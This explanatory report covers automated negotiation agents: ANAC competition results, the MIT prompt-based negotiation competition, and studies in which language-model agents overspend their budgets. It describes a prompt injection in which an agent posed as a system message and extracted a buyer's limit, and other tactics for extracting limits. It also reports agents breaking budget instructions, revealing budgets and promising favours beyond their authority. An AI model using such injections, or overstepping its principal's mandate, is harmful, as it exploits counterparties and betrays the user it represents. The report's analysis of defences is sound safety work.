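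The 2026 league rewarded this kind of deception. An agent could earn up to one point from the deal, and the two sides divided another point according to how well each had estimated the other's preferences. The organisers measured this with a rank correlation, which is 1 if the estimate puts all the deals in the right order, 0 if it does no better than chance and −1 if the order is exactly reversed. They rescaled it to run from 0 to 1. If Anna's agent achieves a correlation of 0.6 and Bart's achieves 0, the rescaled values are 0.8 and 0.5, so Anna's agent gets 0.8/1.3 of the extra point, or about 0.62. An agent can therefore win this league without getting the best deals for its principal.

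The rule for accepting is often the shortest part of the program. A typical agent accepts any offer at least as good as the one it is about to make, and lowers this threshold when little time remains. The program also compares each offer with the reservation value, so unless there is a bug, an opponent can't persuade it to accept less.

### What wins, and against whom

An agent's rank against one set of opponents is a poor guide to how it would do against another. *A Baseline for Non Linear Bilateral Negotiations* reports that an agent called DoNA came second in the 2014 competition, but every other agent outperformed it in a further experiment with fewer opponents and more varied scenarios. The organisers' sample agent also fell in 2026. In March it led a trial run with 5,155 points, ahead of the Boulware agent's 4,686, according to ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League (ANL)* (2026). On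 the season's closing leaderboard, in ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League* (2026), it came last with 1,245, while the leader, ChangAgent, had 5,154. By then the sample agent was facing 39 teams' agents, and all those teams could have studied its code. The scenarios had changed too, so the opponents may not explain the whole drop.

*ChargingBoul* (2025), which describes a 2022 entrant, lists social welfare, the sum of both sides' utilities, as one of that year's two main measures of success. The other measure in ANAC has usually been the agent's own utility. A principal who pays for a representative presumably cares more about the agent's own utility, while a regulator deciding whether to encourage such agents might care about social welfare.

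In 2025 the main league required agents to negotiate several deals in a row. A "center" agent bargained with a series of "edge" agents, and its score depended on the combination of deals. In one scenario the center was a job hunter who negotiated salary and office days with several employers and kept the best offer. RUFL and SAC Agent tied for first place among the 12 finalists:

| Agent | Score as center | Score as edge | Final score |
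|---|---|---|---|
| RUFL | 0.714 | 0.084 | 0.399 |
| SAC Agent | 0.733 | 0.064 | 0.399 |
| UFunAtAgent | 0.686 | 0.078 | 0.382 |

For these three agents, role mattered far more than strategy. The two roles have different utility functions, so their scores aren't strictly comparable, but the pattern fits the theory of outside options, in which a job hunter who can choose among several employers is in a better position than any one of them.

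Computing limits shaped the strategies. If each of four negotiations can end in 100 ways, there are 100 million combinations. Aydoğan and colleagues call this "memory explosion" the league's biggest challenge. RUFL built a tree of possible future deals, estimated how likely each was and stopped searching at a fixed depth. SAC Agent used reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, to decide how quickly to concede. It ignored future deals and still tied with RUFL, so looking ahead was not obviously worth the extra computation.

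Simple rules also did well in the supply chain league, where each agent runs a factory, bargains with many suppliers and customers at once, and pays penalties if it breaks its contracts. In the version with perishable goods, the top four scores in 2025 ranged only from 1.0892 to 1.0915. The previous year's winner, CautiousOneShotAgent, had the highest score, and three new agents shared the title. CostAverseAgent avoided losses, Rchan adjusted its demands to its estimate of the market, and AlmostEqualAgent tried to share the surplus to reach agreements quickly. In the version where factories can store goods, AS0 won with 1.009 by refusing any price that didn't cover its production and storage costs. Aydoğan and colleagues note that for the second year in a row, the winners relied on such rules of thumb rather than complex models of their opponents.

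From 2020 through 2024, every finalist in this league beat the previous year's winner, but that stopped in 2025. The 2026 season also suggests slower progress in the simpler version. In the scores listed by ANAC (2026), Rchan was third among the new entries with 10,479 points, against 10,575 for the leader. AS0 had fallen to tenth in the harder version. These results are from leaderboard runs before the final.

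This is mildly good news for anyone without the best negotiator. In a crowded market with simple contracts, a cautious agent with a few sensible rules can come within a fraction of a percent of the leader. But all of these agents could read their own costs and profits from the simulation.

### Bargaining with people

ANAC ran a league for agents that bargain with people from 2017 to 2022. It returned to human-agent bargaining in August 2025 with a pilot at a conference in Montreal, where attendees bargained against programs over trade goods, groceries and tools for surviving on an island. Talks failed if they reached five minutes or 100 offers without a deal. A person who took 20 seconds over each reply could make at most 15 offers in five minutes, even if the program answered instantly.

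ANAC's *HAN 2025 Pilot* (2025) lists 27 participants and 1,452 negotiations. The two sides reached agreement in 49% of trade negotiations, 47% of island ones and 40% of grocery ones. The winners, Hossein Savari and Shota Takayama, scored 95.6 and 95.4 out of 100, while the averages across all negotiations were between 30 and 36.

The winners' results are a poor guide to how most people would do. Savari had negotiated 177 times, and Takayama, who had written Rchan, had negotiated 203 times. For anyone who played a scenario more than four times, only the best three scores counted. Players could therefore turn down mediocre deals and try again without lowering their scores, which may also explain why so many talks failed. The pilot had no group with representatives, so we can't tell from it whether a representative would have helped.

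The new league held its first full edition in 2026 and openly included language models. Agents could send text with their offers to inform or persuade their human partners. ANAC's *Call for Submissions* (2026) allowed teams to build an agent just by changing a language model's prompts. It also described plans for an optional qualifying round against language models that imitated people with different personalities, before finals with human negotiators recruited online. The organisers ranked agents by the utility they achieved and also asked the human partners how they perceived the agents.

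The runs before the final don't show an advantage for slower, more elaborate agents. In the last of these runs, reported in ANAC's *Tournament 19180 Results*, Closerv22 came first with a running time of 28 seconds, and NegotiatorX came second with 36 milliseconds. AdaptiveBargainNegotiator took 104 seconds and finished near the bottom. The long times would be consistent with calls to a language model, but ANAC doesn't label the entrants by method.

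A customer who chose a representative by its rank in these runs would be choosing largely at random. Each agent negotiated only 24 times, and the results varied so much that an agent's average could easily be off by 850 points in either direction, while only about 930 points separated first place from tenth. The same version of Gunner_Agent came second in one run and second to last in another.

### Where the utility function comes from

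ANAC agents start with exact preferences, the information that a real representative would find hardest to get. The buyer's weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 are correct because the organisers set them. A human buyer has no such numbers in mind and may not have thought about the lock at all.

Several of the competition's organisers have raised this problem. In *When Will Negotiation Agents Be Able to Represent Us?* (2017), Baarslag, Kaisers and colleagues asked why almost nobody used autonomous negotiators outside research. They expected that people would soon be too slow for some negotiations, such as household devices repeatedly renegotiating energy contracts. But they thought agents weren't yet ready even to renew someone's mobile phone contract. They noted that research on negotiating agents often treats the user's preferences as "externally given".

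Getting those preferences from the user is called preference elicitation. Even a weighted sum over five issues with five options each needs 25 scores and five weights, and most people would tire of the questions before the end. Baarslag and colleagues suggest that the agent should ask during the negotiation, and only when the answer is likely to be worth bothering the user for. The bicycle buyer's agent needn't ask about a lock unless the seller offers one. This saves the user effort, but it brings back the delay that the agent was supposed to remove. If the question comes up while the buyer is at work, the agent must wait until the evening or guess.

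The answers may also be unreliable. People can reverse their preferences when the same outcome looks like a loss rather than a gain. They also care about saving face, being listened to and preserving the relationship, which a typical ANAC utility function leaves out. Baarslag and colleagues think a function could include some of these concerns, though someone would first have to measure them.

Most research at the time dealt with single encounters, but many useful negotiations happen repeatedly. Neighbours who trade stored electricity could give some up today in return for more next week, which requires a record of favours or some measure of reputation. The main ANAC league for 2026 excluded this by banning agents from saving anything between negotiations. The 2021 and 2022 editions invited agents to learn from earlier encounters, but only about their opponents. The user's own wishes can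 also change over months, and an agent that doesn't check will keep pursuing the old ones. This drift can occur even if the original utility function was perfect.

Baarslag and colleagues also doubted that people would hand over control without understanding the consequences. They proposed that agents should explain the range of possible outcomes in ordinary terms, give worst-case limits and call in the user when necessary. They argued that an agent should be predictable to its user but not to its opponent, who could exploit that. They left open whether an agent should lie for its user, which the 2026 league later rewarded. ANAC (2026) plans to test their idea of people and agents sharing the work in a 2027 league, where a person and an agent will bargain as a team against a third party.

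Language models have reduced some of these obstacles. In 2017 a user needed an expert or special software to turn a purchase into a list of issues and options. A language model can do much of this from a few sentences, ask follow-up questions and explain an offer without technical terms. It can also bargain with a person who doesn't know what a utility function is. Entrants in the MIT competition wrote prompts instead of coding strategies.

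Agents built on language models still have to find out what the user wants. A buyer can forget to mention the delivery date in a prompt as easily as on a form, and a model that fills the gap with a plausible guess may hide the omission. A fluent explanation doesn't guarantee that the agent chose a deal for the reasons stated. It also remains difficult to handle changing preferences and to decide when to interrupt the user. Language models may even be worse at enforcing the user's limits, because a limit written in a prompt is less certain to hold than a numerical check in an ANAC agent.

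A developer could combine the two approaches by having a language model write the utility function and a conventional program do the bargaining. The program would respect the limit, but it would also act on any mistake in the function. Suppose the model gives the bicycle buyer's price a weight of 0.8 and the delivery date 0.1, instead of 0.6 and 0.3. Paying $75 and waiting a week, without a lock, now scores 0.52, while paying $80 for delivery tomorrow scores 0.50, so the program chooses the cheaper deal. With the buyer's real weights, the cheaper deal scores 0.435 and the other 0.6. The buyer saves $5 but has no bicycle for a week, and the deal still looks like a success by the program's own score. The used-car experiment tests whether people's written instructions contain enough information to prevent such mistakes.

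## The MIT competition: what wins between language-model negotiators

An ANAC agent accepts or refuses an offer by comparing two numbers, but a language-model agent decides by following written instructions, so two agents running on the same model can bargain very differently. In February 2025, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) held an International AI Negotiation Competition in which every agent used the same model and only the instructions, or prompts, differed. No entrant could therefore win by having a faster or more capable model.

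Michelle Vaccaro and Jared Curhan led the study with three colleagues, and OpenAI provided the model. According to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), the results have since appeared in the journal *PNAS*.

### One model, 197 sets of instructions

The competition had 278 participants, about a quarter of them from the United States. Roughly 31% said they had considerable or extensive negotiating experience, and 19% had no background in computer science. Participants didn't need one, because an entry was just written instructions for how the agent should bargain.

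Entrants first practised on the sale of a used lamp. In the preliminary round, language models following 254 prompts bargained over a used table, a scenario the entrants hadn't seen. The organisers told entrants how they had done compared with others, and the entrants revised their prompts. In the final round, models following 197 prompts negotiated the price of a used chair, an employment contract and a rental contract. Each prompt had to work for both sides of every scenario, so it couldn't include any one principal's wishes.

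The agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap model from 2024. The organisers told it to pretend it had never learned anything about negotiation, then gave it its role, the facts of the scenario and the entrant's advice. This made the agents follow the prompts more closely, but probably also made the prompts matter more than they would in a normal product. At the prices the organisers list, an average rental negotiation cost less than a fifth of a cent, which supports Shahidi and colleagues' point that an agent's time is cheap.

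Every agent met every other agent twice in each scenario, once in each role. That makes 38,612 negotiations per scenario in the final round and 180,098 in the whole competition.

In the chair scenario, the buyer could get a similar chair from a shop for $120 and the seller could sell the chair to a shop for $40, so the surplus was $80. At a price of $90, the seller claimed $50 of value and the buyer claimed $30. If they failed to agree, both got zero. In the contract scenarios, each side could earn up to 3,500 points from the terms, and got 500 if the talks failed. The value created was the sum of both sides' points.

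The organisers also counted messages and measured the counterpart's satisfaction by having an AI agent fill in a standard questionnaire about fairness, the relationship, the outcome and the process. In a separate check, an AI read transcripts of negotiations involving people and guessed how those people had answered. Its guesses had a correlation of 0.58 with their real answers, so the AI ratings are only a rough guide to how a person would feel.

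| Negotiation | Talks that ended in a deal | Lowest average for an agent | Highest average for an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used table | 75% | $3.46 | $61.29 |
| Used chair | 68% | $9.80 | $49.13 |
| Employment contract | 69% | 1,258 points | 1,882 points |
| Rental contract | 63% | 1,378 points | 2,460 points |

The best chair negotiator earned five times as much as the worst, using the same model and facing almost the same opponents. A principal with a badly written prompt could therefore do poorly despite having the same technology as the other side. The agents also failed to agree in almost a third of the chair negotiations, even though there was always $80 of surplus to share.

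### Warmth and dominance

The organisers had a larger model, GPT-4.5, score each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth (being friendly and showing empathy) and separately for dominance (being firm and pressing one's own interests). One researcher scored a fifth of the prompts by hand and mostly agreed with the model.

Warmer agents did better on average, but they got slightly worse terms in the deals they made. The table shows how an agent's result changed with 50 more points of warmth, holding dominance constant:

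| Negotiation | Change across all talks | Change among completed deals |
|---|---|---|
| Used table | +$6 | −$6 |
| Used chair | +$3 | −$1 (could be chance) |
| Employment contract | +112 points | −33 points |
| Rental contract | +226 points | −90 points |

Warm agents came out ahead because they reached more deals. A completed employment contract was worth about 4,290 points to the two sides together, almost regardless of who negotiated it, while failed talks left them with 1,000. An extra 50 points of warmth was associated with 338 more points of value created, or about 10 more deals per 100 negotiations. The same calculation gives about 12 for the rental contract. "Value created" in this competition therefore mostly measured whether the agents reached a deal. So did the counterpart's satisfaction, which hardly varied among completed deals.

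Warm agents may have gotten worse terms on average partly because they reached deals with difficult counterparts that colder agents would have lost.

The evidence that dominance improves an agent's results is weaker. In the chair scenario, agents that scored 50 points higher on dominance earned about $3 more on average, or $4 more among completed deals. Dominant agents also got about 28 more points in completed employment contracts. In the table and rental scenarios, dominance had no clear effect on what an agent earned.

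Walsh, in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, reports that aggressive agents were more likely to reach an impasse. The organisers' statistics suggest that coldness was the problem, because dominance had no clear link with impasse in any of the four scenarios after they accounted for warmth. More dominant agents did have longer conversations, by about two messages for every 50 points of dominance, and longer conversations failed more often.

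Two entries illustrate the difference. The Art of the Deal scored 100 for dominance and 0 for warmth. In one match it was selling the chair and mocked the buyer's offer of $125, which was more than the shop charged. It held out for $140, so the buyer left. Therapist 2.0 scored 85 for dominance and 95 for warmth. It asked a buyer friendly questions about the living room and sold the chair for $126 with a small cushion.

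That buyer would have saved $6 by going to the shop. The seller's principal would have had to find a cushion, which the score did not include. Another warm entry, Mr. Nice Guy, had instructions to offer unrelated favours, such as building the counterpart a free website. An agent that makes such promises may win a competition while exceeding the authority its principal meant to give it.

In Walsh's article, Curhan cautions that warmth may count for less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side may stay and put up with rudeness. In the chair scenario, both sides could deal with a shop instead. A tenant with nowhere else to live is less able to punish a landlord's cold agent by leaving.

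An agent gained even more from its counterpart's warmth than from its own. In the table scenario, an agent earned $13.50 more when its counterpart's prompt had 50 more points of warmth, and $6 more when its own did. Dominance mainly moved money from one side to the other. In completed chair deals, an agent gained about $4 from 50 more points of its own dominance and lost about $4 if its counterpart had 50 more.

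Nevertheless, entrants made their agents tougher after seeing how they ranked. Among the 157 people who entered both rounds, the agents' average warmth fell and their average dominance rose. Each side in the ANAC example of the two bicycle traders had a good reason to choose a stubborn agent, but in the MIT competition colder agents generally got worse results for their own side, so many entrants may have misjudged what would help them.

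These are correlations across prompts. Each agent faced nearly the same set of opponents in the same roles, so the large differences between their averages come from the prompts. But the organisers didn't assign warmth at random. People who wrote warm prompts may also have told their agents to ask more questions or to avoid walking away, and either could explain the extra deals. The dominance score has a similar problem, because it included ordinary bargaining advice on opening offers and using alternatives. A causal test would take the same prompts and change only their tone.

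The warmth and dominance scores also leave most of the variation unexplained. Together they account for 1% or less of the variation between individual negotiations. Much of the luck averages out over hundreds of matches, so the scores explain more of the differences between agents' averages, about 10% to 27%, as the organisers' figures imply.

### Reasoning before replying

The overall winner, NegoMate, was told to prepare in writing before it bargained. This is chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. NegoMate listed its goals, ranked the issues, set a walk-away point, guessed what the counterpart wanted and compared strategies. Its prompt also included safeguards to keep the counterpart from seeing these notes.

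Writing the notes first can help because a language model generates each part of its text based on what came before, so an offer that follows a ranked list of issues is more likely to reflect that ranking. NegoMate reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations. It did better than about 99% of entries on value created, 93% on value claimed and 97% on the counterpart's satisfaction.

The organisers don't report how much reasoning itself helped NegoMate, which also had a detailed negotiation plan and protection for its notes. Any of these could have contributed. A fair test would run the same prompt with and without the written preparation. Many newer models reason before answering unprompted, so an entrant today might gain less from asking for it.

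The preparation didn't prevent basic mistakes. When NegoMate was selling the chair to an entry called Elite Negotiator, it set a minimum of $100 in its notes, even though its only alternative was worth $40. Later, after the buyer offered $90, NegoMate accepted an "offer of $100". In its next message, it thanked the buyer for the $90 offer and asked for $110. It eventually sold the chair for $100, a good price, but a less patient buyer might have left.

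Reasoning also takes time, but the organisers measured efficiency by the number of messages, so an agent could think for a minute before each reply without being scored as less efficient. Where delays matter, a principal would have to weigh better preparation against slower replies.

### Talking an agent into giving up its limit

Inject+Voss took a different approach. Its creator, Taivo Pungas, is chief information officer at Pactum, the company behind Walmart's chatbot, so he has a commercial interest in showing that companies need more than a bare language model to negotiate for them. Still, the organisers' records confirm that his main trick could work.

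In one match, Inject+Voss was selling the chair and the buyer opened at $100. Inject+Voss sent a message that looked like a request from the system. It asked the buyer to list its current, next and final offers, and falsely said the seller wouldn't see the answer. The buyer listed $100, $110 and $120. Inject+Voss accepted $120 and took the whole $80 surplus.

The buyer's agent had little reason to treat the message as suspect, partly because it arrived in the same form as a request from a user, and developers train models to be helpful to users. Pungas says in *How I Negotiated My Way To Being 'Most Valuable'* that the platform passed all the negotiation messages to the model as "user" messages, with labels for the two roles.

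Some of his other tactics didn't need a disguised instruction. He found he could often learn roughly how far an agent would go by claiming to have lost its earlier offers and asking for a reminder. In another, he started with a reasonable price and slowly made it worse while adding absurd extras, such as bags of chips or a wedding invitation. The extras kept the conversation going until the agent accepted the least it was allowed to take. A filter that looks for suspicious commands could miss both tactics, because each message might look like normal haggling.

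Pungas also tried to convince agents that they had already offered him a better price, and to trigger their safety training, but neither worked. He did notice that once an agent had revealed what it would accept, it tended to stick to that, which makes a disclosure especially damaging.

Pungas gives no success rates for Inject+Voss, but many opponents must have resisted it or failed to reach a deal with it. In the chair negotiations, a seller or buyer that extracted the other side's limit every time would have averaged about $80, but no agent averaged more than $49.13.

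Pungas says he won the award for the most value claimed, but Inject+Voss ranks second on that measure in the organisers' analysis. The agent was in the bottom 4% for counterpart satisfaction, which kept it from doing well overall. None of the scoring criteria penalised deception directly, so the low satisfaction rating was the main penalty for it. Because satisfaction mostly reflected whether the two sides reached a deal, the low rating may be due as much to failed talks as to resentment of the trick.

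Outside a competition, a seller who will never meet the buyer again has little reason to care about a bad rating. The buyer's principal may not know anything went wrong, because $120 was within the limit and the conversation ended politely. In MIT Sloan Executive Education's *AI meets negotiation*, Curhan lists some bots' gullibility among his main lessons from a summit on AI and negotiation. An attacker can also put false claims or instructions in a business listing, as in the Magentic Marketplace experiments, but here the normal exchange of offers was enough to exploit the buyer.

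### Keeping the limits in code

Pungas proposes a hybrid in which the language model reads and writes messages, while conventional software does the arithmetic, checks the limits and stops the other side from reinterpreting what was agreed. This resembles the combination of a language model and an ANAC-style program, but its main purpose is to protect the agent from its counterpart.

For the chair, such a system could work as follows. The buyer enters the $120 limit in a program that the language model can't read. When the seller asks for $130, the model extracts the price and other terms from the message. The program, which alone can accept a deal, compares them with the buyer's preferences and decides to offer, say, $85. The model receives only that figure and writes a polite reply. Before the reply goes out, the program checks that it contains the right price and makes no extra promises.

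If the seller then asked for the buyer's final offer, the model would have nothing to reveal. It might invent a number, but the program would block any message containing an offer it hadn't approved. Absurd extras, such as a bag of chips, wouldn't win concessions either, because they would add almost nothing to the program's score. The program could also keep a list of unsettled terms. Pungas thinks many negotiations in the competition failed because the agents never discussed everything they could have traded.

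Checking the limit only at the end would be much less useful. A program that only blocked prices above the buyer's $120 limit would have approved the $120 deal with Inject+Voss. It would have stopped the $126 purchase from Therapist 2.0 but allowed the same buyer to pay $119. To protect more of the surplus, the program has to keep the limit secret and control how quickly the agent concedes. Agents in the consumer price experiments also disclosed budgets and broke limits even when nobody was attacking them.

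A hybrid can still fail when the model converts language into numbers. If the model reads "$90 plus delivery" as $90, the program will evaluate the wrong offer. The model could also reveal something the program doesn't track, such as that the buyer is moving house tomorrow. And a patient counterpart could estimate the limit by watching how the offers change, as ANAC agents do.

*LLM Rationalis?* gives some independent reason to take decisions about concessions away from the model. It compared people with four leading language models, including in six scenarios that gave one side more power. People adapted to the situation, while the models tended to start at one extreme of the range in which a deal was possible and aim for a fixed point, whatever their bargaining position. But a fixed formula for concessions would have the same weakness, so the program would need to account for things like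 a rival offer or an approaching deadline.

Pungas doesn't report a test of the hybrid. A useful test would give the same model the same mandate with and without the program, then try his tactics on both versions. It should count lost deals as well as leaked limits, because an agent that refuses every unusual request could be very secure and still get nothing for its principal.

It should also use current models. GPT-4o-mini was a small model even when the competition took place, and one agent running on it answered a $100 asking price by mentioning a $120 chair elsewhere and suggesting a price closer to $120. Newer agents may be far better negotiators. *PieArena language agents negotiating against Yale MBAs* claims that its agents outperform trained business students at Yale. But an agent that bargains well can still answer a question it should refuse. Before trusting an agent with a real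 limit, a principal could give it a fake one, then pose as the counterpart and ask for a reminder of its best offer.

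## Consumer price bargaining: unequal agents and broken limits

Every agent in the MIT competition ran on the same model. Outside a competition, a customer's assistant and a shop's agent will often run on different models, and one may be better. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) simulated thousands of sales between unequal agents. The side with the weaker model generally got a worse price, and some agents spent more than their principals had allowed.

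All nine models in the experiment are now old, so its failure rates are out of date. The kinds of failure are still worth knowing because some reappear in newer models.

### How the simulated sales worked

Zhu and colleagues collected the list prices of 100 real vehicles, electronic devices and homes, and used 50 of these products in the main experiment. They had GPT-4o estimate each product's wholesale price, meaning what the seller had paid for it. A Toyota Camry, for example, had a list price of $26,995 and an estimated wholesale price of $21,596. They gave both agents the list price but gave the wholesale price only to the seller's agent.

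The buyer's agent also had a budget, which Zhu and colleagues set at one of five levels:

| Budget | How they set it | Budget for the Camry |
|---|---|---|
| High | 20% above list price | $32,394 |
| Retail | List price | $26,995 |
| Mid | Halfway between list and wholesale price | $24,296 |
| Wholesale | Wholesale price | $21,596 |
| Low | 20% below wholesale price | $17,277 |

At the lowest level, a sale would force at least one side to break its limit, so the right result is no deal.

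The buyer's agent wrote first, and the two agents took turns for at most 30 rounds. After each round, GPT-4o extracted the seller's latest price and judged whether the buyer had accepted it, refused it or wanted to continue. The nine models tested were five from OpenAI (o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5), two from DeepSeek (V3 and R1) and two small Qwen2.5 models from Alibaba, with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters. Each model played both roles against every model, including itself, for a total of 20,250 negotiations.

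The main measure of success was the price reduction rate:

price reduction rate = (list price − final price) / list price

If the Camry sells for $24,000, the rate is 2,995/26,995, or 11.1%, and the seller still makes $2,404 over the wholesale price. At a rate of 20%, the seller would make nothing over wholesale, so a difference of two or three points is a substantial part of the seller's margin.

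### What a weaker agent costs its principal

To express the differences in money, Zhu and colleagues treated DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model and GPT-3.5 and the two Qwen models as weak ones. They compared seven pairings on the 39 cases in which every pairing closed a deal. The baseline had DeepSeek-R1 on both sides. Each Camry price below is the car's list price reduced by the pairing's average price reduction rate.

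| Buyer's model | Seller's model | Price reduction rate | Camry at that rate | Average payment compared with baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.11% | $25,346 | Baseline |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 2.99% | $26,188 | 2% more |
| Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.14% | $26,147 | 2% more |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.08% | $25,624 | 1% more |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.35% | $22,311 | 14% less |
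| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-7B | 13.09% | $23,461 | 8% less |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 11.27% | $23,953 | 7% less |

Buyers with a weak agent paid about 1% to 2% more than in the baseline. On the Camry, a buyer would pay $842 more with GPT-3.5 than with DeepSeek-R1, which is 16% of the difference between the list and wholesale prices.

The weak sellers' prices were about 7% to 14% lower, which Zhu and colleagues describe as earning that much less. Profit can fall by a larger percentage than price. If the Camry sold for $22,311 instead of $25,346, the seller's margin over wholesale would fall 81%, from $3,750 to $715.

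The average payment was about $1.4 million, so expensive homes dominate the percentages in the last column. The comparison also leaves out every case in which one of the pairings failed to agree, so it doesn't count the deals that a weak or stubborn agent lost.

Equally fast and capable agents didn't produce an equal split either. In the baseline, the Camry's seller would keep more than two-thirds of the difference between list and wholesale price, probably in part because the buyer's agent didn't know the wholesale price.

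The seller's model affected the price far more than the buyer's did. Price reductions differed by only 2.6 percentage points between the best and worst buyers when GPT-3.5 was the seller, but by up to 14.9 points between sellers when GPT-3.5 was the buyer. Zhu and colleagues don't isolate the cause, but it may be their set-up, in which talks start from a list price that both sides know and a sale happens when the buyer accepts the seller's latest price. A seller's agent can therefore do well just by refusing to lower its price, since the buyer's agent can't tell whether the refusal is a bluff. A weak seller's agent lowers the price for almost anyone who asks. In a transcript in *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), an agent trained to sell held firm by telling one buyer after another that it couldn't go below its list price of $34.99.

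A better agent therefore saves a customer only a modest amount if the shop also has a good one. Small sellers have more to lose when they face a large buyer's software, as Walmart's suppliers do. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025), a university news article about the experiment, warns that suppliers without ample resources could lose millions.

A high price per sale doesn't guarantee a high total profit. GPT-4o-mini had the highest profit margin of any seller but closed too few deals to turn it into a high total profit. GPT-3.5 and the Qwen models closed many deals at thin margins. GPT-4.1 balanced margin and number of deals, and made 13.3 times as much total profit as GPT-3.5. The o3 model got the best prices as both buyer and seller, but as a seller it closed fewer deals than average at every budget level, much like a stubborn agent in ANAC.

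Zhu and colleagues also had six Qwen2.5 models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, bargain with each other. The larger models got better prices as both buyers and sellers. A customer whose assistant ran a small model on a phone would therefore be at a disadvantage against a shop whose agent ran a larger one in a data centre. Anthropic found the same gap in Project Deal, an experiment with real goods.

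### Tight budgets: broken limits and endless bargaining

No buyer's agent exceeded its budget when the budget was at or above the list price. All the breaches happened at the three lower levels, although the percentages here cover all five:

| Model | Buyer exceeded the budget | Seller sold below wholesale |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.76% | 7.91% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.25% | 5.75% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.78% | 2.14% |
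| o4-mini | 2.98% | 0.31% |
| o3 | 2.73% | 0.46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.18% | 0.71% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.69% | 0.50% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.53% | 0.87% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.36% | 1.79% |

People with little money face a higher risk than the overall rate in the table. Qwen2.5-7B exceeded the budget in 11.76% of all its negotiations as a buyer, which works out to nearly 20% of its negotiations at the three lower budget levels.

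The buyer's prompt included three explicit instructions not to exceed the budget, one of which added "under any circumstances". Stanford HAI describes a buyer who hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone that typically costs $1,000. The agent negotiated a discount and bought the phone for $900. A separate program that checked the limit, as in Pungas's hybrid, would have blocked the purchase.

Sellers' agents also broke their limits by selling below cost, mostly when the buyer's budget was below cost. At that budget level, Qwen2.5-7B sold at a loss in almost 18.5% of negotiations. Even o4-mini sometimes did so, though it never sold below cost at any other budget level.

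The o3 and o4-mini models negotiated better than GPT-4o-mini but exceeded their budgets several times as often. Zhu and colleagues found that better negotiators tended to have fewer failures overall, but the correlation of −0.67 covers only six models and could be due to chance.

When the buyer's budget is below the seller's cost, the buyer's agent should end the negotiation. Some agents instead kept asking for a lower price until the 30 rounds ran out, even after the seller had stated a firm minimum. Zhu and colleagues call this negotiation deadlock, and it was especially common with Qwen2.5-7B on a low budget. The wasted computing costs little, but the agent could have spent that time trying another shop.

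### Generous budgets: overpaying and settling early

Four of the models, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5 and both Qwens, sometimes paid more than the list price when they had a budget 20% above it. In many of these conversations, the seller's agent asked early on how much the buyer could spend, and the buyer's agent revealed its budget despite an instruction not to do so unless necessary. The seller then asked for a price close to that figure, and the buyer accepted without objecting.

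A program that enforced only the budget wouldn't prevent this. With a budget of $32,394 for the Camry, it would approve a price $5,399 above the advertised price. The principal could also forbid paying more than the list price, but a used bicycle or a repair job may not have one.

Zhu and colleagues also found that a buyer's agent with a generous budget tended to accept the seller's price as soon as it fell below the budget, even though its instructions were to get the lowest price possible. The average price reduction rate fell as the budget rose, and the highest and lowest averages were nearly 9 percentage points apart, which would be about $2,400 on the Camry.

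The budget limits themselves may explain part of this gap. A buyer who sticks to a budget of $24,296 can buy the Camry only at a discount of at least 10%, while a buyer with $32,394 can buy it even at list price. Among completed sales, the first buyer would have a larger average discount even if both agents bargained equally hard. Comparing the two highest budgets would be fairer, because neither rules out the list price.

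Still, the behaviour points to an easy mistake in writing a mandate, which is to confuse the budget with the reservation price. A budget is what the principal can afford, and it may be far above the reservation price. Someone with $32,394 in the bank who could buy the same Camry from another dealer for $26,000 should refuse to pay more than that. If the agent sees only the bank balance, it may treat $27,000 as a bargain. Zhu and colleagues point out that real shopping agents may base their strategy on information such as account balances and spending limits.

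Conventional negotiating programs have the same weakness. The bicycle seller's ANAC-style agent starts at $140 and concedes steadily to $60. A buyer's agent that starts at $20 and rises steadily towards a limit of $100 meets it at $80. If the buyer raises the limit to $140 because they can afford it, the agents meet at $92, and the buyer pays $12 more for the same bicycle.

An artificially low limit can rule out good deals, and the limits that Zhu's agents broke were tight. A better mandate would state the limit separately from a target price and explain the principal's alternatives. *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a test of price bargaining, tells the buyer's agent in its prompt that its score is the reservation price minus the price it pays, so each dollar saved raises the score. But Zhu's prompt also included an instruction to get the lowest possible price, so better wording may not be enough.

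### Supply contracts and a game-theoretic benchmark

A price alone doesn't show whether two agents found the best deal available. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) tested whether agents did so with supply contracts, where they had to agree on both a quantity and a total payment. The study used newer models than Zhu and colleagues did, along with a few old ones.

The seller makes a product for $30 a unit, and the buyer resells it for $60. Demand averages 80 units when high and 40 when low, and only the buyer knows which applies. Suppose it is high and they agree on 80 units, the most profitable quantity. Some units will probably go unsold, so the buyer can expect revenue of about $4,561, not the $4,800 it would get from selling them all. Making the units costs $2,400, which leaves a surplus of $2,161. Any payment between $2,400 and $4,561 benefits both sides. A buyer's agent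 that didn't account for unsold units might agree to pay $4,700, expecting a profit of $100 when the average result would be a loss of $139.

As a benchmark, Liang and Xu calculated how two perfectly rational negotiators would behave in what economists call a perfect Bayesian equilibrium. Each would use the best strategy against the other's, and the seller would revise its estimate of demand after seeing what the buyer offered or refused. These negotiators would always reach a deal, after 1.25 rounds on average, and would create nearly all of the possible surplus.

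The main part of the experiment consisted of 2,160 negotiations in which each of nine models bargained with a copy of itself. The flagship models were GPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Pro and Qwen3-Max. The baseline models were GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Qwen2.5-14B.

| Models | Reached a deal | Share of possible surplus created | Accepted a deal that lost money for one side | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
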